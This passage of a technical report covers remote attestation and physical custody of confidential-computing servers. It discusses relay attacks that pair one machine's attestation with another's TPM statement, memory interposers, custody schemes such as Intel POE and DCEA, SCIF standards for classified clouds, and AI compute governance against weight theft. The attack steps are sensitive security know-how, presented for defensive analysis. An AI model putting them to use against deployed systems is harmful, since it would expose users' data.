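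| Google's own servers | Not disclosed | Asserted (connector signals) | Not disclosed | Documented (attestation of hardware and firmware) | Documented for Private AI Compute, excluding the AMD platform |
| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Amazon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

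## Proving remotely that a server stands in a guarded data center

A remote user can't see where a server is, and an ordinary attestation looks much the same whether the server is in a guarded data center or an attacker's workshop. The company that runs a service usually knows which data center it rents from, but its customers must rely on what the company tells them.

To show remotely that a server is in a guarded data center, several schemes add a signature from someone who has custody of the server or has seen it. They also have to tie that signature to the server's attestation, because an attacker could otherwise combine a genuine signature for one machine with a genuine attestation from another.

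### A relay attack

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe such a combination as a "mix-and-match" attack. Suppose a user sends data only to a server that supplies both an Intel report on the software in its TEE and a signed statement from a TPM that a cloud provider has certified. An attacker could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker rents a server in the provider's guarded data center and starts the approved software on it. They start the same software in a TEE on a second server, in a workshop, with an interposer on its memory.
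2. The user sends a fresh challenge, 7391.
3. The workshop server returns an Intel report that contains 7391, the fingerprint of the approved software and the server's public encryption key.
4. The attacker forwards 7391 to the rented server. Its TPM signs a statement that contains 7391 and measurements of the same software.
5. The attacker sends both documents to the user.

Both signatures are valid, both documents contain the right challenge, and both describe approved software. The user therefore encrypts the data with the workshop server's key, and the attacker uses the interposer to extract it. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues similarly passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own.

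To stop the attack, the user has to be able to tell that the two documents came from different machines.

### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google sign

On an Azure confidential virtual machine, a small Microsoft program called a paravisor runs inside the TEE, beneath the customer's operating system. It provides a virtual TPM, which is a TPM implemented in software. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the resulting evidence, which has three signed parts:

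- The processor signs a report that measures the paravisor. The report also contains a hash that ties it to the virtual TPM's key.
- The virtual TPM signs measurements of the customer's operating system.
- Microsoft signs a certificate for the virtual TPM's key, which leads back to a root certificate for Azure's virtual TPMs.

The verifier checks the certificates from Intel or AMD and from Microsoft, recomputes the measurements from the startup log, and confirms that the processor's report refers to the same virtual TPM. These checks stop the relay attack. A genuine paravisor in the workshop would report its own virtual TPM's key, which Microsoft has not certified, and an altered paravisor that reported the rented machine's key would have the wrong measurement.

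The paravisor is the weak point. Microsoft has published its source code, but outsiders can't rebuild the program from it to confirm that the running version matches. Customers can leave all the checking to Microsoft's verification service, which issues a signed result, but they then trust Microsoft for both the evidence and the result.

Amazon's Nitro attestation is simpler. Amazon signs a single document containing the measurements of the customer's isolated program, and the document can also include the challenge and the program's public key. The verifier checks one chain of signatures back to Amazon's root certificate. The relay attack fails because the attacker has no second document to substitute, and a workshop server can't obtain Amazon's signature.

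But the Ritual engineer does not count Nitro as a hardware TEE, because it lacks the memory encryption that Intel and AMD use. Nitro cannot protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. It offers the clearest proof of custody among the large clouds, but its users also depend more on that custody.

Google does not sign a custody statement for its ordinary confidential virtual machines. Its Confidential Space product issues a Google-signed token, but it runs only containers (packaged applications), not whole virtual machines of the customer's choice. Google was reportedly developing a way to tie its other virtual machines to servers in its custody through a processor identifier, possibly due by the end of June 2026. Customers should assume this tie is missing until they find a Google signature over the identifier.

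Some services already use these signatures to decide which servers to admit. Secret Network, the blockchain network that TEE.fail attacked, lets servers hosted on Azure join without manual approval. Servers hosted elsewhere must be on an approved list or be voted in by the network.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel has designed a custody statement that any operator could issue, including a small hosting company. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed document that ties one Intel platform to a named owner. The platform's identifier, the PIID, already appears in Intel's attestation evidence. The owner, or somebody acting for it such as a provisioning service, signs the endorsement, and Intel does not.

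A verifier who receives an attestation and an endorsement proceeds in four steps:

1. Check the issuer's signature and trace it to a root certificate that the verifier already trusts.
2. Confirm that the endorsement and the issuer's certificates are within their validity periods.
3. Compare the PIID in the endorsement with the one in the attestation. They must match exactly.
4. Read the names of the owner and the issuer, and decide whether this issuer may speak for this owner.

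In the relay attack, the Intel report contains the workshop server's PIID. The attacker can obtain the rented server's endorsement, but it contains a different PIID, so the third step fails.

The fourth step is easy to neglect. Intel's verifier reports the owner's name but does not evaluate it, and the specification leaves each user to find out which issuers to trust. An attacker could set up their own issuer and endorse the workshop server as the property of a famous cloud company, and only users who reject unknown issuers would notice.

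Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* presents the endorsement as a way to establish who physically controls the hardware. The only claim the current format allows is the owner's name, with no field for the building, the inspection date or the state of the case. A user has to infer from the name that the server is in one of the company's guarded halls, which is less certain if the company also runs small sites or test laboratories.

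An endorsement can also remain valid after what it states is no longer true. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the specification includes no way to cancel an individual one. Its example endorsement is valid from June 2, 2026 to June 2, 2031. If the owner sold the endorsed server in June 2028 and did nothing else, the buyer could present a valid endorsement for another three years.

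Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and suggest two other remedies. The operator can perform a factory reset, which gives the platform a new PIID, so the old endorsement no longer matches anything. The issuer can also revoke one of its own certificates, which is the remedy for stolen servers because a thief would not perform the reset. Revocation cancels every endorsement issued under that certificate, so issuers could keep a separate certificate for each batch of servers to limit the disruption.

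By late 2026, Intel had released parts of this system. The specification is not yet a standard, and the July 2026 draft expires in January 2027 unless renewed. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's developer forum, announces the first version of a tool for creating endorsements. That version extracts platform identifiers from certificates and attestations, but the announcement does not list signing among its functions. Intel's August release notes for the Windows version of its attestation software do not mention endorsements (Intel, 2026), though this is weak evidence because Intel is retiring that version.

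No large cloud provider or independent hosting company had adopted the endorsement when the Ritual engineer compared them. Operators have a reason to wait. Intel has described a future version that would put the endorsement inside the attestation, so anyone who built a separate system to distribute endorsements now might have to scrap it. AMD had announced no equivalent.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

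Rezabek and colleagues propose another design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines Intel's evidence with evidence from a TPM. It has two versions, depending on who runs the software beneath the confidential virtual machine.

In the managed version, the cloud provider runs the host and supplies a virtual TPM. As the virtual machine starts, the virtual TPM records measurements of the machine's firmware, operating system and settings in registers. Intel TDX keeps its own registers for much of the same software. For example, one TDX register covers the operating system's kernel and startup settings, which a TPM records in registers 2 to 5. The verifier compares the two sets and rejects a mismatch. The virtual machine can also make the comparison itself and reveal only whether the two sets match.

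Matching registers show that two chips recorded the same software, but not that the chips are in the same server. Rezabek and colleagues treat the relay attack as irrelevant to this version because a trusted provider runs the host. But the attacker in the example above is a customer with a workshop, who can run identical software on both servers, so comparing registers alone would probably not stop the attack.

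The bare-metal version is stronger. The customer rents a whole server, including a physical TPM, and installs the host software, which the verifier does not trust. The design links the parts as follows:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the firmware, the host's kernel and the program that provides the virtual TPM. The physical TPM stores these measurements.
2. The physical TPM releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if the measurements have the expected values.
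3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its Intel report.
4. The verifier checks the Intel report, the cloud provider's certificate for the physical TPM, and the virtual TPM's statement, and confirms that the key in the report is the one that signed the statement.

A relay attacker would have to make the workshop server report the rented server's key, then get the rented server to answer requests from outside. Approved host software should refuse those requests. If the attacker altered it to forward them, the measurements would change and the physical TPM would not release the key. The defense therefore depends on somebody having reviewed the host software and found no way to make it forward requests.

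The team built the bare-metal version on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and reports practical overheads. They also proved mathematically that the design behaves like an ideal TEE that can attest to its location, even when the host software is malicious. The proof rests on several assumptions about the physical world:

- The cloud provider does not tamper with its servers, and it issues correct certificates for the TPMs in its buildings.
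- Nobody altered the server before it arrived.
- The operator clears sensitive keys from any server that leaves.
- Nobody can forge a hardware signature or extract a key that the TPM protects.

The first three are what custody records, inspections and seals are supposed to establish, so the proof can't replace any of them. If an insider carried a plug-in TPM from the data center to a workshop, for example, its certificate would still be valid.

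TEE.fail makes the fourth assumption questionable. An attacker who stole the workshop processor's signing key could write anything into an Intel report, including the rented server's TPM key. The link between the two halves would then prove little, and the verifier would have to rely on the TPM's evidence alone. Azure's link has the same weakness. Intel's endorsement resists this attack better, because the certificate for the stolen key contains the workshop server's own PIID.

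DCEA does not currently work with AMD's processors, which lack registers for measuring software after launch. It also does not work on Azure, where the TEE's measurements and the virtual TPM's cover different software. Arm's confidential computing design has suitable registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no ordinary servers that used it in 2025.

### The Proof of Cloud alliance

Proof of Cloud is also the name of an alliance that publishes its own custody checks, for cases where an operator can't or won't sign a statement. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion, which all run blockchain networks or related services, announced a joint effort after TEE.fail. The alliance defines three levels:

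- Level 1. Human witnesses verify that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control.
- Level 2. The server supplies cryptographic evidence of its location, using the DCEA approach.
- Level 3. Somebody monitors the server continuously.

Only Level 1 was in use when the Ritual engineer wrote in the first half of 2026. The alliance's website accepted attestations and checked them through systems run by Phala and Nillion. The alliance also promises in its charter to keep a public registry as an append-only log, but outsiders could not search it. Without the log, they cannot easily check which servers the witnesses approved or whether anyone later changed an entry.

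The relay attack fails at Level 1 if the verifier checks the processor's identifier in the Intel report against the list, because no witness has approved the workshop server. Chuang and colleagues describe a similar but stricter approach, in which users keep their own list of processors known to be in secure places and send secrets only to those.

The table compares the schemes, assuming that the attacker has not stolen a signing key.

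| Scheme | Who vouches for custody | Does it stop the relay attack? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel report plus an unlinked TPM statement | The cloud provider | No | Possible today |
| Azure's virtual TPM | Microsoft | Yes, if the paravisor is sound | In use |
| Nitro attestation | Amazon | Yes | In use |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner or its delegate | Yes, if the verifier trusts only suitable issuers | Draft specification and first tool released |
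| DCEA, managed version | The cloud provider | Probably not by comparing registers alone | Research design |
| DCEA, bare-metal version | The cloud provider | Yes, if the host software refuses outside requests | Research prototype |
| Proof of Cloud, Level 1 | Human witnesses | Yes | In use by early 2026, without a searchable registry |

### What a custody signature leaves open

Suppose an operator endorses a server in June, and a technician fits a DDRop interposer in September while replacing a fan. The processor, its PIID and the TPM are unchanged, and the server is still in the guarded hall. Every scheme in the table would accept the server, because none checks whether the case stayed closed. Apple's hardware ledger has the same limitation.

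If the technician copied the server's signing key instead, forged reports from anywhere in the world would match the endorsement, and the operator would have no reason to act until somebody noticed the theft.

Schemes that rely on an operator's signature therefore require the user to trust the operator. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the data center as a neutral third party, relying on the common argument that a cloud company has too much business to lose by tampering. That argument is weaker for a small operator with little reputation to lose, and it may not hold at all under an AI agreement.

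A reader of the Ritual engineer's essay asked whether its argument just amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that the known attacks require physical access, and that custody by a large cloud provider keeps attackers away from the hardware today. Both have a point, because an endorsement gives a user good reason to believe that the server isn't in a stranger's workshop, but no new reason to trust the people who work in the data center.

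Using several operators makes it harder to falsify a result undetected, but it can make a leak more likely. Suppose three independent operators run the same calculation, and each has a 2% chance of being compromised. An attacker has to compromise all three to falsify the result without their answers disagreeing, and the chance of that is 0.0008%. But if each operator also holds the user's secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 6%. The user could split the secret so that no operator has all of it, but the calculation would then be considerably slower.

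Independent witnesses make a bigger difference, because they can contradict the operator. To endorse a server in a workshop, an operator would have to deceive or corrupt the witnesses as well as sign a false statement. As with the dummy servers, the witnesses would have to disconnect the machine from every network while they challenged it, so that no other machine could answer for it.

The witnesses also need to be independent in practice. The Ritual engineer notes that Phala rents servers from ordinary hosting companies, which don't provide custody statements, and uses Proof of Cloud to make up for this. Phala also runs one of the systems that check attestations for the alliance, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Witnesses from competing companies, or from an organization that sells no computing, would be more convincing.

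A team that spent 15 minutes checking each of 50,000 servers in person would need 12,500 hours, or about six years of ordinary working days. By then, the operator would have replaced many of the servers the team had checked.

A single visit also shows only who held the server that day, and even unannounced repeat visits could miss a TEE.fail attack. Level 3's continuous monitoring could cover the time between visits if the witnesses, rather than the operator, controlled the sensors and received their alarms. No one had deployed it when the engineer wrote.

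## Classified government cloud regions

US military and intelligence agencies also rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. For classified work, they approve the facility before any data goes in, rather than relying on a signature to verify where a server is. People with security clearances run the machines. These are the most heavily guarded data centers that commercial cloud companies are known to operate, although much about them is secret.

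### Four companies' classified clouds

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, opened its first region for Top Secret data in 2014 and its first for Secret data in 2017. It has since added a second of each. AWS (2025) announced the most recent, Secret-West, in October 2025. The Top Secret regions are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to Amazon's ordinary cloud.

Microsoft's Top Secret cloud followed in August 2021, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Top Secret Azure Cloud for Feds* (2021). It started with more than 60 services. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced authorization for another 26, including the service that provides OpenAI's models. Oracle (2023) announced its Top Secret authorization in August 2023.

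In May 2025, *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level* (Palmer, 2025) announced that Google's air-gapped system could hold the military's Secret data. Google already had approval for Top Secret work. The system can run in Google's data centers or close to military operations. A smaller version travels in a rugged case and can stay disconnected indefinitely, so its physical protection depends on whoever hosts it.

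Classified government clouds now run recent AI models. Google offered Gemini at the Secret and Top Secret levels by May 2025, and Microsoft made GPT-5.2 available at both levels in January 2026. According to Amazon, CIA analysts use language models to translate material and find intelligence they might otherwise miss.

In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction due to begin in 2026. The total includes GovCloud, Amazon's unclassified government cloud, and the announcement gives no separate figure for the classified regions. In June 2026, Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available through October 2030, for moving their systems to its cloud. That same month, the NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, launched a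 cloud with Amazon for nuclear information classified as Secret (NNSA, 2026).

Smaller companies are entering the market too. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports a plan to run the AI cloud of CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, inside data centers accredited for intelligence work.

### What the government approves

A classified cloud needs approval for its computer systems and, in many cases, for the rooms that hold them. Intelligence Community Directive 503 covers intelligence agencies' computer systems. The Defense Department rates cloud services on its own scale, where Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5 are for unclassified data and Level 6 covers data classified up to Secret. The scale does not cover Top Secret systems, and Microsoft lists approval under Directive 503 for its Top Secret cloud.

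The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires agencies to handle sensitive compartmented information only in an accredited room or building called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). This information is intelligence that a person needs specific permission to see, even if they have a Top Secret clearance.

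Secret data doesn't automatically need a SCIF. Microsoft mentions Directive 705 only for its Top Secret facilities, while the reseller Carahsoft's *Technical Comparison & Benefits* lists it for Microsoft's Secret facilities too. Oracle (2024) says it builds all its national security regions in facilities that meet the directive.

The head of an agency, or a senior official acting for them, can waive a requirement if there is a documented need. The person who grants waivers cannot also accredit the facility. Other agencies must be able to use any facility accredited without a waiver, so in practice agencies accept one another's inspections.

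### Walls that show a break-in

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires the walls, floor and ceiling to show visible evidence of unauthorized penetration, so the room itself acts as a tamper-evident enclosure.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) requires a site security manager to write a construction security plan. The official who will accredit the facility must approve the plan before a building contract is awarded. US companies do the work, preferably with US citizens, and the manager inspects the site throughout construction. The plan may also include identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches.

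The rules for building a SCIF are stricter outside the United States. Specially trained technicians watch uncleared workers to stop them from planting listening devices. The plan must also cover how the builders buy, ship, store and inspect their materials. Wallboard for an overseas SCIF therefore needs a chain of custody much like the one a careful operator keeps for servers.

The walls can be fairly ordinary. Inside the United States, three layers of 5/8-inch wallboard on studs may be enough if there is another layer of security around the room, such as a fence with a controlled gate. Without that outer layer, a room approved for open storage, where staff can leave classified material outside a safe, also needs steel mesh or half-inch plywood in its walls. A server hall probably counts as open storage, because nobody can lock a running rack in a safe. Overseas, the specifications recommend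 the same reinforced walls to give five minutes of protection against forced entry. A concrete vault, by comparison, needs walls at least eight inches thick.

Data centers need a lot of cooling, and every air duct is a possible way in. A duct opening larger than 96 square inches generally needs steel bars or a grille, and a port so an inspector can check that nobody has cut them.

Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that can reveal the data it is processing. Controlling these signals is called TEMPEST. A specialist reviews the plans and decides whether the room needs shielding, such as foil-backed wallboard. Many SCIFs may not need it if the surrounding land is secure enough to keep eavesdroppers at a distance. Shielding could also weaken the signal from a hidden transmitter like those in the GUNMAN typewriters.

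### Alarms and entry

An empty SCIF must have motion sensors and door switches. To test a motion sensor, someone takes four steps at one step per second, and the alarm must sound in at least three of every four trials. A door alarm must sound before the door opens by more than its own thickness.

The rules for resetting alarms are much stricter than those for chassis sensors in ordinary servers, some of which reset when the lid closes. Staff must turn off any automatic reset, and only a person cleared for the facility may reset an alarm, after inspecting the room and investigating the cause. Circuits that detect tampering with the alarm equipment stay active when the rest of the system is off for the working day. If an alarm zone produces more than one false alarm in 30 days, someone has to find out why and fix it.

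For open storage inside the United States, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes, or 15 if the facility has an outer layer of security. Someone can fit a DDRop interposer in minutes. With a 15-minute response, an intruder who broke through the wall of an empty server hall and set off a motion sensor might finish and get away before guards arrived. But the alarm and the hole in the wall would give the operator a reason to inspect every server in the room.

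The alarm is much less useful against staff, because the motion sensors only have to be on when nobody is there. A data center staffed around the clock may rarely be empty, and a technician allowed in the room does not set off the alarm.

Controlling who enters is therefore more important. Ideally, a cleared person at the entrance recognizes everyone who comes in. An automated system must check two of three things: a badge, a PIN, or a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. Its manufacturer must certify that the chance of admitting an unauthorized person is no more than one in 10,000.

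Staff must test the alarms twice a year. The accrediting official or a delegate is responsible for inspecting the facility. A 2019 revision added provisions on searching for surveillance devices.

These rules on construction, alarms and entry protect the room, but they do not require intrusion sensors on servers, seals on their lids or reference images of their boards. Agencies may well add such requirements in classified contracts, but there is no public evidence either way.

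### Cleared staff and isolated networks

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information. AWS supports its Top Secret cloud around the clock with cleared US citizens, and Oracle staffs its regions with employees who hold the highest clearances.

Clearances make it harder for a spy to get a job in the data center, but they provide no record of what a technician does after opening a server, and people can change after vetting. Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA document about intercepted routers, was a contractor with a clearance.

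The number of people with access matters as well as how carefully the government vets them. Suppose 500 cleared people can reach the servers, and each has a 0.1% chance of being recruited by a foreign intelligence service in a given year. The chance that at least one is recruited is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With 50 people, it would be about 5%. (These figures are invented, and they assume that each person's decision is independent.)

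Isolated networks limit what a recruited technician could do. Oracle connects its classified regions only to government networks, such as SIPRNet for Secret data and JWICS for Top Secret. Software updates enter through a cross-domain system, a controlled gateway between networks with different classifications. Data can leave only after the customer authorizes the transfer and someone removes anything that should stay inside.

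An implant like the NSA's beacons could not contact its owners. A stolen attestation key would also be less useful, because an attacker would have to present the forged report to someone on the classified network. But a technician could install an interposer that stores data, then come back for it later. Malicious code could also arrive in an ordinary update.

### Comparison with an ordinary region

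The table compares a typical commercial region with the public requirements for classified regions and the companies' descriptions of them. Practice varies among commercial regions, and some classified regions may go further than the public requirements.

| Layer | Ordinary commercial region | Classified region | Known cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | The company chooses its builders and site controls | Approved security plan; US builders | No public figure |
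| Perimeter | Fences, guards and locked doors | Walls, floor and ceiling that show penetration | No public figure |
| Alarms | The company sets the response time | Response in 5 or 15 minutes; only cleared staff may reset | No public figure |
| Entry | Badges, often with a second check | Recognition by cleared staff, or two automated checks | No public figure |
| Staff | Company background checks | Government clearances | No public figure |
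| Network | Connected to the internet | Isolated, with controlled gateways | From about a month to more than a year for new AI models |
| Emanations | Usually no special protection | Specialist review; shielding if needed | Significantly more if added after construction |
| Server hardware | Commercial parts, with checks that companies rarely describe | Mostly the same parts, with some additional checks | No public figure |

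The best public figures on delay concern AI models. Microsoft worked for about 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its Top Secret cloud, according to Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024). The model became available there in May 2024, about 14 months after its public release. GPT-5.2 followed only about a month after its own release, so most of GPT-4's delay seems to have come from setting up and approving the service for the first time. These figures don't isolate the effect of physical security.

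Other companies' software can take longer to reach classified regions. AWS describes compliance paperwork for its classified clouds that takes months and deployments that take years, and it has started a program to help its partners through the process.

Sharing an approved region can save organizations the time needed to build their own. Amazon opened its Secret-East region to defense contractors' own classified work in June 2026. According to Amazon, a contractor can set up a new environment there in days, rather than the months it usually takes to buy hardware and build a facility. But Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) describes the service as the result of a "yearslong effort" with two defense agencies.

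The cost of the security is harder to find. Oracle advertises its classified regions at the same price as its commercial ones, but its costs may still be higher, because a company can spread the cost of a building across other contracts or accept a lower profit. Amazon's $50 billion works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, but that is an upper limit on spending and includes unclassified regions, so it is little help in estimating how much the guards, walls and clearances add.

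### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department computer systems for nearly a decade. The systems were sensitive but unclassified, and were outside the Secret and Top Secret clouds. The engineers worked remotely and had no physical access to the servers. The case is still relevant because Microsoft relied on cleared staff to supervise people it could not clear.

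The Defense Department restricts access to its sensitive data to people who meet citizenship and screening requirements. Microsoft met this rule by hiring US citizens with clearances as "digital escorts". Engineers in China worked out what needed doing, and the escorts did it on the government system. But ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether the engineers' instructions were safe.

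Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the arrangement, but ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department, and the plan didn't mention foreign engineers, in China or elsewhere. According to ProPublica, Pentagon officials under three presidents did not notice the practice.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work in July 2025. It also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, another service for unclassified government data. In September, the Defense Department banned cloud companies from using staff in China on its systems and required them to log maintenance by their other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

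There is no public evidence that any of the engineers misused their access. But the arrangement shows how a clearance can satisfy a rule without providing the protection the rule was meant to give. A similar problem could arise in a guarded server hall, because SCIF rules allow uncleared workers to enter for some repairs with a cleared escort. An escort who watches a technician replace a memory module can object to an interposer only if they can recognize one.

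The details missing from Microsoft's plan are just as relevant to physical inspections, because officials who approve a facility mainly from the operator's documents may never ask about a practice the operator left out.

### Is this the upper bound?

Among publicly known commercial cloud facilities, classified regions probably have the strongest physical security for buildings and staff. The case that their servers are also the most physically secure is much weaker.

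Classified regions use hardware from largely the same supply chains as other clouds. Amazon's planned expansion uses its own Trainium chips and NVIDIA's AI hardware, both of which it also offers to commercial customers. The building's fences and alarms would not stop a chip altered at the factory, because staff would bring it in.

The companies make some additional checks. Palmer writes in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that the hardware for Google's air-gapped system meets strict supply chain requirements and that a specialist team looks for vulnerabilities in "select components". She doesn't specify which components, or whether the team examines every unit or only a sample. AWS follows NIST's catalog of security controls in its Top Secret cloud, but its website cites Revision 4, which predates the catalog's separate section on supply chains.

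Apple has published more about inspecting and sealing its AI servers than any of the four companies has about its classified ones. Using Apple's process and housing the servers in a building that meets Directive 705 would probably be more secure than doing either alone. No company has publicly described doing both, although a government could be doing so in secret.

Physical security also leaves the software exposed. In November 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported that hackers had broken into a system that the Air Force runs on all four companies' clouds. They reached its control plane, the software that manages the rest of the platform, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). They had entered earlier in the year, and the Air Force discovered them only during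 an upgrade. They reportedly did not compromise any classified systems. An air gap should block attacks that come directly from the internet, but the Air Force's slow discovery is a reason not to assume that a well-guarded platform is also well monitored.

The arrangement also depends on who owns the data. In a classified region, the US government writes the rules, vets the staff and approves the facility. Most of the secrets inside are its own, and it would be harmed if an insider copied them, so it has a strong reason to look for tampering. An operator trying to hide forbidden AI training from an inspector would instead have a reason to conceal tampering, and could use the same guards and clearances to keep the inspector out.

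## What these practices give AI compute governance, and where states defeat them

Proposals for governing AI compute rely on physical security to stop a state from stealing a company's AI model, and to catch a company or its government secretly breaking a rule about how the company may use its chips. Commercial tamper evidence is better suited to preventing theft, because an operator that might lose its model wants to find any tampering. It is poorly suited to catching violations, because the operator may be the one cheating and produces nearly all of the evidence.

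### What governance proposals require

RAND (2024), a US research organization, devised a five-level scale for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions. The physical requirements rise steeply at the upper levels:

| Level | Attacker | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; regular sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
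| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | No one person, or pair, can reach the machines without further approval; hardware that prevents anyone from editing the logs; TEEs that resist physical attack |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Armed guards; nobody works alone; frequent inspections for drill holes, added devices and replaced cables |

RAND acknowledged in 2024 that confidential GPUs lacked protection against physical attacks. Memory attacks published since show that ordinary Intel and AMD servers lack it too. For its own Level 5, RAND suggests keeping weights in sealed devices that meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3. The highest level in that standard is 4, so no laboratory could certify such a device.

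*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn Level 5 into detailed requirements. The draft is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It borrows from the US construction rules for SCIFs, the rooms where agencies handle intelligence material. Only people who have passed the strictest vetting may work near the machines without an escort, and they must work in pairs. But the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building, whereas a government official accredits a SCIF. That may be enough for a company protecting its own model, but an outside inspector would be relying on the company's judgment of itself.

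In 2024, RAND considered Level 5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that proven technology is enough to achieve Level 5 at a purpose-built site that only runs trained models, although the limits on physical access and connectivity would make the site unsuitable for most other work.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a harder problem, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against an inspector. They focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Their proposals for custody and inspection include:

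- Inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, so that nobody can quietly assemble a large hidden cluster.
- Devices that monitor the AI chips sit in tamper-evident enclosures, and inspectors routinely examine a random sample of them.
- Both sides scan the monitoring devices and take some apart, to rule out hidden functions.
- Both sides guard small computing clusters that exist only to check the other side's claims.

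*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simpler starting point. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure declared chips stay there. The paper argues that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready.

In flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a secure processor beside each AI chip would check or restrict what the chip does. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Kulp and other RAND researchers proposed a related mechanism called offline licensing, in which a chip limits its own functions unless it regularly receives a signed license. Both ideas need tamper response, because evidence of tampering comes too late if the owner can already use the chip freely. Baker and colleagues consider tamper-proofing a major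 unsolved problem.

The strictest proposal, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for continuous on-site verification, including with tamper-proof cameras. If the available methods can't give enough assurance about some hardware, its owner has to switch it off, and inspectors or other approved means confirm that it stays off. The proposal cites the more than 23,000 seals installed at nuclear facilities as a precedent. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because seals work best on equipment nobody needs to open, and technicians regularly open servers.

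*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues. They call the top level, which includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

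### Who gets the evidence

Whether a lid sensor or board image is useful in a given conflict depends on who controls it. The table compares four cases.

| Case | Evidence that remains useful | Who receives it first | Can they trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state attacks an honest operator | Board images, lid alarms, custody records, building alarms | The operator | Mostly, unless the attacker also altered the reference board or the logs |
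| A foreign state recruits an insider | Repair records, a partner's account, checks by another team | The operator's security staff | Yes, if the insider can't edit the records or choose who checks the work |
| The operator cheats | Chip makers' sales records, inspectors' own findings, reports from staff | Inspectors | Only if the operator could not have produced or altered it |
| The host state compels the operator or seizes the site | Blocked visits, sensors that stop reporting, an open seizure | Customers and other governments | It shows that they have lost access, but not what happened inside |

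### A foreign state attacks an honest operator

Commercial practices work best against outside attackers, because the people who collect the evidence want to find the attack. An attacker who intercepts a server during shipping has to get past the lid sensor, the arrival check and any comparison of board images, while one who breaks into the data center has to get past the guards and alarms.

Building security varies a lot between sites. RAND describes a data facility in Chicago where robbers incapacitated the guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. The operator of such a site could not expect to keep out a state. It would notice missing servers, but a spy would try to leave everything looking unchanged, as Soviet intelligence did with the embassy typewriters.

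An outside regulator may still learn nothing, because the operator receives the evidence first and could lose customers by disclosing it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never learns of most attacks by well-resourced states. A regime that relies on operators' own checks therefore needs to require them to report suspected tampering, and perhaps to give some protection to those that report promptly.

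### A foreign state recruits an insider

Experts asked by RAND estimated that leading state hackers would have a 60–80% chance of stealing model weights by bribing or persuading an employee in a standard operation, and a more than 80% chance in a top-priority one. These estimates assume an average technology company with basic security, so they don't apply directly to a guarded data hall with vetted staff.

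Vetting screens for people who might betray their employer, but a recruit may do so unknowingly. RAND notes that an agency can hide its identity and pretend to be paying someone to try a new product. A technician might believe that an interposer was a diagnostic tool.

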